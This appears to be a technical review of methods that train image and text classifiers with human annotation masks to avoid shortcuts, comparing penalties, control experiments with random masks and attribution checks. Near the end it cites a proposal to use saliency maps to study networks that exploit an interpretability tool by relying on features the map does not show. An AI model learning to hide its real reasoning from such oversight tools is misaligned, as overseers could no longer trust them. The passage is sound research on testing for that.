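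Rieger and colleagues tested the method on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. About half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancerous ones do, so a network can learn that a patch means "benign". The team detected the patches automatically by colour. They measured AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one. On test images without patches, AUC was 0.87 with ordinary training, 0.89 with contextual decomposition and 0.75 with the Ross penalty. Leaving the patched images out of the training set nearly matched contextual decomposition, with an AUC of 0.88. The comparison puts the Ross penalty at a disadvantage, because memory limits forced the team to use small batches and try few settings.

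*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods under the same conditions. The table shows their test accuracy. The second dataset adds grey squares to Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Ross penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
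| Ross penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Ross penalty with influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Reward for highlighting the right region (HINT) | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Extra training images with the shortcut altered | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The original penalty matched or beat most of its replacements. No method raised accuracy on ISIC, but a gain on benign lesions without patches may not show in overall accuracy if the network also misses more cancers.

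Friedrich and colleagues also scored how strongly different attribution maps highlighted the shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, the Ross penalty lowered this score from 23.1% to 0% for input gradients, which the loss trains directly. For LIME, which the loss does not train, the score fell from 59.8% to 32.1%, so the effect carried over only partly. Contextual decomposition had a more serious problem, because its accuracy gain on Decoy MNIST hardly depended on what the masks marked. The gain was 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 points with arbitrary ones.

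*Using Explanations to Guide Models* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) tested explanation losses on everyday photographs, using the bounding boxes supplied with PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. It generalised the Ross penalty to penalise the square of any attribution outside the box, and compared this with a new "Energy" loss that maximises the share of positive attribution inside the box. The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between this share and classification performance. With boxes for 25 VOC images, 1% of the training set, the share rose by up to 23 points while F1 fell by 0.3. Since the loss optimises that share, the increase mainly shows that a few boxes are enough to change the maps.

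Their test on Waterbirds-100 shows that the Energy loss changed the network's behaviour. In the training images, waterbirds always appear over water and landbirds over land, while the test images show both kinds of bird over both backgrounds. With boxes for 1% of the training images, the loss raised accuracy on waterbirds over land, the worst group, from 43.4% to 56.1%, though the network still misclassified nearly half of these images.

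A penalty at the input may also leave the shortcut active deeper in the network. Zhang, Williams and Toni, in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, found this in networks trained with the Ross penalty on X-rays with text tags in the corners. They instead penalise the activations of convolutional layers at the positions that correspond to the marked region, which avoids second derivatives. A ResNet-18 completed 36.7 training steps per second with their method, 12.5 with the Ross penalty and 38.5 with ordinary training. On knee X-rays, networks trained with the Ross penalty got clearly worse when the tags no longer matched the diagnosis, while those trained with the activation penalty barely changed.

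### Changing the irrelevant features directly

Heo and colleagues do without an attribution method. Their loss changes the irrelevant features and requires the same answer:

task loss + α × max ℓ(f(x + ε·m), y), over all ε with every |ε_d| ≤ κ

Here ℓ is the classification loss, m is the annotation mask, and κ limits how far each irrelevant feature can move. In the step example, training with κ = 1 can move the shortcut from 1 to 0, which reveals the change in the score that the gradient does not capture.

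Finding the worst change exactly takes too much computation, so the team tried three approximations. One averages the loss over random noise. Another takes seven gradient steps towards the change that raises the loss most, as in adversarial training. The last uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each irrelevant input value with a range and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer, ending with a lower and an upper limit for each logit. Training then uses the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for the others, so a small loss guarantees a correct answer for every change within the input ranges.

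The table gives worst-group accuracy (the accuracy on the group where the network does worst) and the training time on ISIC relative to ordinary training. The groups are the ten digits in Decoy MNIST, healthy and diseased leaves in Plant, and cancerous, patched benign and unpatched benign lesions in ISIC. In Plant, the masks cover the background of each leaf photograph, and the test images have a uniform background.

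| Training | Decoy MNIST (harder variant) | Plant | ISIC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 1 |
| Ross penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 2.3 |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | not given |
| Adversarial search | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 4.9 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 2.2 |
| Adversarial search + Ross penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 7.0 |
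| Interval bounds + Ross penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 3.5 |

On this variant of Decoy MNIST, where the decoy fills half the image, neither approach worked well alone, but the combinations nearly solved the problem. Heo and colleagues use a linear model to explain why perturbations failed. In this model, D irrelevant features each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every irrelevant feature, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10, that weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.09 for 100, because the model can average out the noise across them.

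The Ross penalty can shrink gradients on the digit as well as on the decoy it is meant to suppress. In the network trained with it, the median gradient size on the decoy half was only 0.0023, but the ratio of decoy to digit gradients was 0.26. In the network trained with interval bounds, the decoy gradients were much larger, at 6.7, but the ratio was only 0.05.

A more direct test makes the ISIC scores less impressive. Heo and colleagues took benign images with a patch and painted over the patch with its average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained with adversarial search, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for networks trained with interval bounds plus the Ross penalty. Results varied widely between runs, but even the networks trained with the second method evidently still used the patch.

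### R4: penalising the worst gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) return to gradients in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. Their method, R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", penalises the largest gradient that occurs anywhere near the training example:

task loss + λ × max ‖m · ∇f(x + m·ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε

R4 perturbs only the irrelevant features and penalizes only their gradients. In the step example, the Ross penalty at x = 1 is zero. R4 with ε = 0.3 searches from 0.7 to 1.3, where the score is still flat, so its penalty is also zero. With ε = 0.5, the search reaches the slope and finds a gradient of 10. The radius ε therefore has to be large enough to cover the changes that matter.

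The authors justify the loss with a Taylor expansion. If d is a change to the irrelevant features and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·d + ½ dᵀH d

The Ross penalty shrinks the middle term but not the last one, which describes how the gradient changes. Ghitu and colleagues argue that R4 limits both. They conclude that if the gradient on the irrelevant features is at most δ throughout the ball, the output changes by at most δε(1 + ε/2).

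Their proof wrongly assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivatives. The function 0.01·sin(100x) has a gradient of at most 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. The conclusion still follows, more simply, from the mean value theorem. Moving a distance of at most ε through a region where the gradient never exceeds δ changes the output by at most δε, which is a tighter limit than theirs. This argument also covers ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. At x = 1 in the step example, a Taylor expansion of any order predicts no change.

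The maximum is again too expensive to compute exactly, and R4 has three versions that approximate it:

- Rand-R4 samples random changes to the irrelevant features and keeps the worst result.
- Adv-R4 searches for the worst change with gradient steps. Like random sampling, it can miss the true maximum.
- Cert-R4 applies interval bounds to the backward pass as well as the forward pass, which gives a range that is certain to contain every gradient in the region. It can overestimate the maximum but never underestimate it.

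Interval bounds overestimate the gradient's range because they treat units as independent. With ε = 0.7 in the step example, x ranges from 0.3 to 1.7 and either ReLU unit may be on or off. The first contributes a gradient between 0 and 10 and the second between −10 and 0, so the computed range is −10 to 10. The true gradient is never negative, because the second unit cannot be on while the first is off. Such errors build up over many layers. Ghitu and colleagues report no certified results for their two largest networks, a ResNet-18 and the language model BERT.

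The formulas for the three versions also differ from the stated loss because they measure how far the gradient moves from its value at x, not how large it is. A model with a constant gradient of 2 on the shortcut would incur no penalty under these formulas, although the stated loss would penalise it. An implementation therefore also needs to penalise the gradient at x.

### Scores on Decoy MNIST and ISIC

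Ghitu and colleagues used a version of Decoy MNIST with small squares in the corners, which is much closer to the original than the half-image variant is. Each cell gives average accuracy across groups, then worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9% / 22.4% | 82.0% / 51.7% | 70.8% / 52.5% |
| Ross penalty | 92.2% / 85.4% | 72.5% / 63.0% | 74.5% / 64.8% |
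| Interval bounds + Ross penalty | 93.1% / 88.1% | 83.3% / 70.9% | 76.5% / 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 93.3% / 88.9% | 87.3% / 78.2% | 67.2% / 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 93.5% / 89.5% | 85.7% / 66.7% | 79.6% / 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 97.0% / 94.7% | 85.4% / 71.5% | 82.7% / 82.3% |

Cert-R4 clearly did best on Decoy MNIST, where results hardly varied between runs. The ranking is less certain on the real photographs. Rand-R4 scored highest on ISIC but did poorly on Plant, where its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points.

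On ISIC, the Ross penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Heo and colleagues' group scores suggest how this can happen. In their experiment, the penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered it on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%. A higher worst-group score can therefore come with more missed cancers, which are usually the more harmful mistake. All three versions of R4 raised both average and worst-group accuracy on ISIC.

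R4 also worked on text. Ghitu and colleagues put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" at the start of every negative one, then inserted one of the two at random in each test review. With standard training, the network evidently learned little except the planted word, and its worst-group accuracy was 0.1%. Worst-group accuracy was 64.7% with the Ross penalty and 83.0% with Adv-R4.

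### Few and corrupted masks

Annotating every image is expensive, so Ghitu and colleagues tested the methods with masks for only some of the training examples. On Decoy MNIST, as the number of masks fell, the worst-group accuracy of Cert-R4 stayed nearly the same until none were left. Accuracy dropped quickly with the Ross penalty or interval bounds alone, and more slowly with Rand-R4 and Adv-R4.

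In that experiment, the team reduced weight decay along with the number of masks. When they had kept weight decay constant, every method that used it scored about the same on Decoy MNIST whatever the share of masks. They suspect that weight decay, not the masks, may explain most of the performance in many earlier results. Standard training in the table used no regularisation, so weight decay, as well as the Ross penalty, may account for a good deal of the rise from 22.4% to 85.4%. Cert-R4 also used no weight decay on Decoy MNIST, so weight decay cannot explain its 94.7%.

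Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen annotated examples were enough for the Ross penalty to overcome the shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy by 19.6 points with incomplete masks and 19.9 with correct ones. The difference was larger on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy rose by 24.2 points with incomplete masks and 31.1 with correct ones.

The kind of error in a mask matters too. Ghitu and colleagues shrank, enlarged, shifted and misplaced the masks for R4. Shrinking them did little harm. Enlarging them did the most, because an enlarged mask also covers real evidence and trains the network to ignore it. Rao and colleagues enlarged their bounding boxes by 50% with almost no effect on the Energy loss. Their boxes mark the object, so a larger box only allows the network to use more of the background. An annotator who is unsure where the evidence ends should therefore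 draw a small mask around a shortcut but a generous box around an object.

Cert-R4 is also sensitive to the choice of network. On a version of a skin-lesion dataset with coloured squares in the corners, its accuracy dropped quickly when the team changed the number of layers in the architecture they had tuned it for. Someone using it on a new network would probably have to tune it again, and would need some data without the shortcut to do that well.

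### Does penalising wrong reasons teach the right ones?

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, object that penalising a network for using the wrong features may not make it learn the right ones. They add that people can point to the right evidence more easily than they can list every possible mistake, and that someone who already knows the shortcut could remove it from the data instead. They also worry that the gradients of the task loss and the explanation loss can pull the weights in opposite directions and stall training.

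Their alternative uses annotations that mark the evidence in each image, and it alternates between two steps. The first trains the whole network on the labels. The second passes a copy of the image containing only the marked region through the convolutional layers, and trains an extra linear layer to make the full image's features resemble the copy's. This method still computes the label loss on the full image, whereas foreground-only training trains the classifier on images containing only the marked region.

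Tao and Shokri checked what the networks had learned by training them on simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, then testing them on the heads alone. With 50 training images, accuracy was 58.7% for ordinary training, 61.6% for the Ross penalty and 77.2% for the two-step method. With 1,000 images, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. In a test with shortcuts planted in the training images, the two-step method again did best on clean test images.

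These results show that marking the evidence can help when data are scarce, but they are less informative about the later penalties. Tao and Shokri did not test R4 or perturbation methods, and all their tasks had only two classes. They also acknowledge that their method cannot force a network to use only the right evidence.

This objection is incomplete because the Ross loss and R4 also contain the task loss. Once a shortcut is penalized, the network can lower its task loss only by using other features. If the mask covers every misleading cue and the real evidence is learnable, the network has only that evidence left to use. Decoy MNIST meets both conditions. Cert-R4 classified even its hardest digit correctly 94.7% of the time with random squares, so it must have learned the digits.

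Ghitu and colleagues also reply with a measure of how much the gradients can vary when the input changes. On Decoy MNIST, the ratio of this variation for irrelevant features to that for relevant ones was 0.024 with Cert-R4 and 0.565 with the Ross penalty. But on Plant the ratio was 0.914 with Cert-R4 and 0.909 with standard training, even though Cert-R4 was far more accurate. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has learned to use the right evidence.

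Their measurements on ISIC partly support the objection. The Ross penalty reduced the variation from 0.42 to 0.0017 for irrelevant features, but also from 0.45 to 0.002 for relevant ones. The network became less responsive to both the patch and the lesion, which is consistent with its lower average accuracy.

Rewarding a network for using the right evidence has the opposite weakness, because the network can still use the shortcut as well. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, HINT, the method that rewards the right region, scored 58.2% on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, no better than ordinary training. They recommend marking both the right evidence and the shortcut.

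Neither reply helps with a shortcut that nobody has marked. When Friedrich and colleagues applied the Ross penalty to the patches in ISIC, the new maps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, a possible shortcut they had not known about. An annotator could add the corners to the masks and retrain the network, but only because the maps happened to show them.

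## Control experiments with random and irrelevant masks

A network may improve after training with masks because the masks directed it to the right evidence, or because the extra loss acted as regularisation, a general restraint on training that would have helped whatever the masks contained. Repeating the training with uninformative masks can distinguish between these explanations. The best-known experiments of this kind come from visual question answering, where a network picks an answer to a question about an image.

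### HINT

In visual question answering, the shortcut a network learns is usually in the question. For example, a network can answer that bananas are yellow without using the image. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this by making the common answers to each type of question different in the training and test sets.

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tried to make networks rely on the image by matching their gradients to human attention. The attention data came from people who were shown a question and a blurred image, and sharpened the parts they needed to answer it. An object detector divides each image into regions, and each region gets a human score of E_in / (E_in + E_out), where E_in and E_out are the average human attention inside and outside the region. The network's score for a region is the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the region's features.

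For every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order from people, the HINT loss adds the difference between the network's two scores. Suppose the human scores for three regions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the network's are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The network wrongly ranks the first region below the other two, so the loss is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

With attention data for only 6% of the training set, HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. On VQA v2, the standard version of the dataset, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 63.4%. Applying the same loss to the network's attention weights instead of its gradients did not help on VQA-CP (39.4%). Selvaraju and colleagues attribute this to attention weights being a less faithful measure of how much each region affects the output. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the output had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients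 but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

The HINT paper concluded that its method made the network right for the right reasons. But the rank correlation between the network's scores and human attention rose only from 0.007 to 0.06, a very small change to explain a gain of seven points.

### The negative case analysis

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with wrong human scores for HINT and a related method, SCR (self-critical reasoning). SCR penalises a network when an unimportant region has a larger gradient than an important one. In the "irrelevant" condition, they replaced each human score s with 1 − s, so the least relevant regions became the most important. In the "random" condition, they drew the scores uniformly between 0 and 1. The table shows average accuracy on VQA-CP over five runs.

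| Training | Training set | Test set | Test, yes/no questions | Test, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human scores | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% | 47.5% |
| HINT, irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 47.1% |
| HINT, random | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human scores | 75.9% | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% |
| SCR, irrelevant | 75.7% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 46.4% |
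| SCR, random | 70.0% | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% |
| No scores, all answers pushed to zero | 78.0% | 48.9% | 69.8% | 47.8% |

("Other" leaves out questions whose answer is a number, where every method did badly.)

The wrong scores worked as well as the human ones. Test accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drawing new random scores in every epoch made no difference either.

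The last row shows a method that Shrestha and colleagues designed to test their explanation. On 1% of the training examples, it adds a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one. The method uses no human scores and no gradients with respect to the image, yet it matched HINT and SCR.

They argue that all these methods work by weakening the network's bias toward answers that were common in training. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set, but less common in the test set. A network that becomes less biased toward "no" will therefore do better on the test set without getting any better at using the image. This would explain why training accuracy was lower and why the gains were concentrated in yes/no questions. It also fits the results on VQA v2, where the same answers are common in training and test, and both methods lowered accuracy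 from 64.4% to 61.3%. The small gain that Selvaraju and colleagues had reported on VQA v2 appeared only when fine-tuning used the full training set, not just the examples with human scores.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, show that it is easy to score well on the yes/no questions in VQA-CP, because the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set. Guessing at random according to the inverted training frequencies gets 83% of these questions right, more than either HINT or SCR. They also found that most researchers had used the test set to choose their settings, which favours any method that happens to invert the frequencies.

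The human scores had some effect. HINT's rank correlation with human attention was 0.10 with human scores, 0.05 with random ones and about zero with irrelevant ones. On the "other" questions, SCR did 2.9 points better with human scores than with random ones. However, random scores reduced training accuracy more, and the method with no scores did about as well as SCR with human scores. The 2.9-point difference may therefore reflect only the strength of the regularisation.

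Even with human scores, HINT largely failed to achieve its aim. For 70% of its correct answers, the region with the largest gradient was not among the three that people considered most relevant. The experiment therefore shows that the gains of HINT and SCR did not come from using the right regions, though a network that did use them might still benefit.

### VisFIS

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method whose gains disappear when the masks are random. It adds four terms to the task loss. The annotation mask marks the important regions, and the method hides a region by setting all its features to −1.

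- **Foreground-only training:** the network must give the correct answer when only the marked regions are visible.
- **Uncertainty:** when only the unmarked regions are visible, the network should give every answer the same probability. The loss is the KL divergence between that uniform distribution and the output.
- **Invariance:** the gradients on unmarked regions should be zero. This term is a descendant of the Ross penalty, but it scales each map to unit length and sums absolute values instead of squares.
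- **Alignment:** the map should have a high cosine similarity with the human scores.

Ying and colleagues used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated images and exact masks, GQA has real photographs, and VQA-HAT uses the human attention data from HINT. They left out the yes/no and number questions from VQA-HAT. The table gives accuracy on test sets with changed answer frequencies.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
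|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| Foreground-only term, new random masks at each step | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, correct masks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random masks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS also improved accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points on test data with the same answer frequencies as the training data. A method that only reduced the network's bias toward common answers would probably not do this.

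The content of the masks clearly matters here, but the comparison with random masks overstates how much. On CLEVR-XAI, correct masks beat random ones by 10.5 points but ordinary training by only 7.0, because random masks did 3.5 points worse than ordinary training. The foreground-only term explains most of that drop. If the same random regions stay hidden throughout training, the network has to memorise answers that the visible regions may not support. But when the random masks changed at each step, the foreground-only term used alone raised accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 for correct masks, so more than half of its gain required no annotation.

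Ying and colleagues also randomised the masks for one term at a time and kept them correct for the other three. Accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test set fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random masks for the foreground-only term, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty, but rose slightly to 44.2% for invariance. The invariance term, which is the most like the Ross penalty, therefore gained nothing from correct masks, at least when the other terms already had them.

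#### Plausible maps and correct answers

Selvaraju and colleagues assumed that more plausible maps lead to more accurate networks, but the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14 across the networks that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI. VisFIS lowered the average rank correlation between the maps and the human scores from 0.29 to 0.23, while accuracy rose.

Grouping about four million individual predictions by faithfulness, measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, revealed a clearer pattern. Among the most faithful maps, a prediction with a maximally plausible map had about a 90% chance of being correct, compared with about 12.5% for one with a minimally plausible map. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

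This makes sense, because a map can show whether a network uses the right evidence only if it describes what the network actually uses. But the result is a correlation, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. Easy questions might produce both correct answers and maps that are plausible and faithful, so making faithful maps more plausible might not make a network more accurate.

#### When the masks themselves are wrong

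Inaccurate masks may have hidden some of the benefit of human marks. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that the object detector had correctly detected all the relevant objects for only 30% of the GQA training questions. Researchers had also matched marks to objects by location alone, which marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant when only 2.6 were.

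With the usual training data, VisFIS raised accuracy on the shifted test set by 0.9 points. When Reich and Schultz added the missing objects and corrected the masks, it raised accuracy by 3.3 points over ordinary training on the same completed data. They also varied only the masks while keeping the completed data. On test questions with all the relevant objects present, accuracy was 68.8% with corrected masks and 66.4% with masks based on location. This is fairly direct evidence that mask content matters, since both networks were given the same objects. The corrections brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT, where the questions are less closely tied to particular objects and the annotations are sparser.

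### Chest X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) asked whether networks that generalise better also have saliency maps that agree better with experts. They first used synthetic images with one or two crosses, where the position of a small square indicated the correct label in training and the wrong one in testing. On these images, agreement with the mask and test performance rose together.

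They then built two tasks from real X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two hospital collections. In the second, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the positive training images were taken from the same direction, either front to back or back to front. The test sets reversed these patterns. The masks marked a central circle for the heart task and boxes around the affected areas for pneumonia.

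Each cell in the table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, followed by the overlap between the mask and the pixels with the largest input gradients. The overlap is the area in both divided by the area in either.

| Training | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Foreground-only | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.07 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.08 |
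| Adversarial | 0.68 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.21 / 0.11 |

Foreground-only training shuffles the pixels outside the mask. The activation-difference method penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the original image and of a copy with the background shuffled. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those representations apart and trains the classifier to stop it from doing so. GradMask is a variant of the Ross penalty that uses the difference between the two classes' logits.

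On the pneumonia task, the activation-difference method had the highest AUC but less overlap with the mask than ordinary training, while GradMask had the most overlap but performed at chance. On the heart task, foreground-only training had the highest AUC with slightly less overlap than ordinary training. More overlap with the mask was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better generalisation.

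Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. For example, the hospital or viewing direction can affect the whole image, including the area inside the mask. They also note that a network can learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it, which may explain the low overlap after foreground-only training.

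The study is weaker evidence about the Ross penalty, which hardly changed the maps. Viviano and colleagues tried penalty weights only up to 10, which may have been too low. The study also did not include random masks, so some of the improvements in AUC may come from regularisation.

### Why might random masks help?

Uninformative masks have also helped outside visual question answering. Hong and colleagues found that training with even their brightness masks worked better than training without an explanation loss. They took this as support for explanation-based training, but regularisation would explain it equally well.

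In a review of papers on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Quintin Pope suggests a possible mechanism. His best guess is that training on random saliency labels keeps the network's input gradients small, so its output changes more smoothly with the input.

Suppose the Ross penalty uses a new random mask at each step that marks each feature with probability q, and let g_d be the penalised gradient on feature d. The average penalty is then q Σ_d g_d², which is an ordinary gradient penalty on the whole input with its weight multiplied by q.

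Random scores affect HINT differently. A random ranking puts each pair of regions in the wrong order half the time, so the average loss is half the sum of the differences between all pairs of the network's scores. That loss is zero whenever the network's scores are equal, however large they are. Random scores therefore push a HINT network to respond equally to all regions, which does not necessarily make it smoother. Pushing all answers to zero achieved the same gain without any loss on input gradients, so smoothness may not be the cause of the gain on VQA-CP. Pope's explanation remains a hypothesis, which one could test by measuring the gradients of networks trained with human scores, random scores and no scores.

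Pope thinks alignment researchers should study these methods even if saliency maps prove too crude for supervising advanced AI. Many alignment proposals would use interpretability tools to guide training, but they usually assume tools that can track a network's internal computations, and those tools do not yet scale to a full training run. Saliency maps do, so researchers can already use them to test ways of measuring what interpretability-guided training changes. He expects future tools to be imperfect too, and researchers can use saliency maps to practice training with a tool that a network can exploit.

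He also proposes a test for this exploitation. Researchers would mark every feature that could help with the task and raise the penalty until the map shows almost no importance for any of them. If the network is still accurate, it must be using the features in a way the map does not show. Ross and colleagues' third Toy Color network, trained with both valid rules penalised, came close to this test. Input gradients would fail the test if the network learned a shortcut like the step function.

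### What a control must hold fixed

Teney and colleagues noticed that the questions with human attention data have answers closer to those in the VQA-CP test set than the full training set does. Fine-tuning on these questions might therefore raise test accuracy regardless of the human scores. Shrestha and colleagues used the same examples for human and wrong scores, which makes that comparison fair. A fair comparison with ordinary training would also fine-tune the ordinary network on those examples, using only the task loss.

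Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023), in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, found that training on human maps also makes a network's maps more concentrated, as measured by entropy, which is lower when importance falls on fewer places. Without human maps, the network's maps spread over the equivalent of about 38 of 49 image cells, compared with 27 after training on human maps. Matching only the average entropy of the human maps, with no information about location, already improved the detection of fake faces from unfamiliar image generators. Combining human maps with a separate loss that lowers entropy worked best, so location seems to have contributed too. Uniform random scores do not match the concentration of human marks, but swapping human masks between images would preserve their sizes and typical positions while breaking their connection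 to each image.

The same regularisation strength λ can restrain a network more with random masks than with correct ones, as the training accuracies for SCR suggest. Each condition therefore needs its own tuning, with the same number of attempts and without using the test set. The design also needs to specify whether random masks stay fixed or change during training, since in VisFIS this determined whether they helped or hurt.

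Even a well-matched control is of little use if the network can pass the test without the relevant evidence. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz checked whether correct answers depended on the relevant objects. On a GQA test set with changed answer frequencies, a standard network answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but about two thirds of those answers did not properly rely on the relevant objects.

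## Text classifiers checked with a second attribution method

Random masks test whether the human marks matter, but not whether a network trained on good marks uses the marked words. Saliency accuracy, as Ghaeini and colleagues measured it, can't show this either, because it compares the marks with the same map that the loss trained. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained the map from one attribution method to match human marks, then examined the same network with methods not used in the loss. If the network relies more on the marked words, the maps from these other methods should also shift towards those words. If only the trained map shifts, the network has probably lowered the explanation loss without changing how it classifies.

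### Local and global attribution methods

All the networks started from BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a pretrained 12-layer transformer that can process long texts. Ferreira and colleagues trained them to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, using 6,920 sentences from SST of about 25 tokens (words or word pieces) each. A heuristic derived the marks from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, so no annotator had picked the marked words as the reason for a sentence's label. The out-of-domain tests used long film reviews (Movies and IMDB), Amazon reviews of films and television, and Yelp reviews of businesses. The team trained 15 networks per method, each from a different random seed.

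The explanation loss was the mean absolute difference between the map and the marks. The team trained three kinds of map in separate experiments. The first, attention in the top layer, shows how much the final summary of the text draws on each position. It is a local method because it describes a single layer. The other two, attention rollout and gradient × input, are global methods that trace influence back through the whole network. Rollout does this by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers.

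A local map can mislead because the vector at a word's position no longer represents only that word. Suppose a sentence has a marked word and a shortcut word, and the lower layers mix them so that the vector at the marked position is 20% marked word and 80% shortcut. If top-layer attention puts 90% of its weight on that position and 10% on the shortcut's own position, the attention map appears to show that the model relies mostly on the marked word. After accounting for the mixing, the marked word has only 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the influence and the shortcut has 82%.

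Two further global methods, ALTI and DecompX, took too much computation to use in training, so they served only as checks. ALTI extends rollout by accounting for the vectors that attention combines as well as the attention weights. DecompX splits each layer's output into one part per input word and carries the parts through the network. These two methods gave the most faithful maps in deletion tests on ordinary networks.

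### Joint training changes the trained map

Ferreira and colleagues first trained networks on the usual weighted sum of the two losses, which they call joint training. The table shows how well each map agreed with the marks on SST validation data, measured by AUC. Here AUC is the probability, in percent, that a random marked word scores above a random unmarked one, so 50 is chance level. An asterisk indicates the map that the loss trained.

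| Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient × input | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6* | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7* | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Joint, gradient × input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8* | 61.7 | 57.6 |

Training on attention raised the attention map's score by 43 points and left most of the other maps' scores unchanged. ALTI's score rose by 5.5 points, which is too much to be noise over 15 runs, so the network may have changed a little. On 50 Yelp reviews that the team annotated, however, ALTI's score rose by only 1.2 points.

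The change was also confined to the top of the network. Attention rose from 36 to 79 in the last layer and from 37 to 45 in the layer below, and it hardly changed further down.

The AUC can stay the same even when the words are ranked differently, so the team also compared whole rankings. The average rank correlation between attention maps was 0.57 for two ordinary networks with different seeds, but −0.06 for an ordinary network and an attention-trained one. With DecompX, the correlation was 0.64 in both comparisons. As measured by DecompX, then, an attention-trained network differed from an ordinary one no more than two ordinary networks did from each other.

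Gradient × input is the variant closest to the Ross penalty, although its loss also rewards high scores on marked words. Its own map improved by only 3.1 points, with a standard deviation of 4.7 across the trained networks. Rollout improved by less than one point. In both cases training barely reduced the loss, so these results provide little evidence about whether a network can satisfy a global map without changing what it uses.

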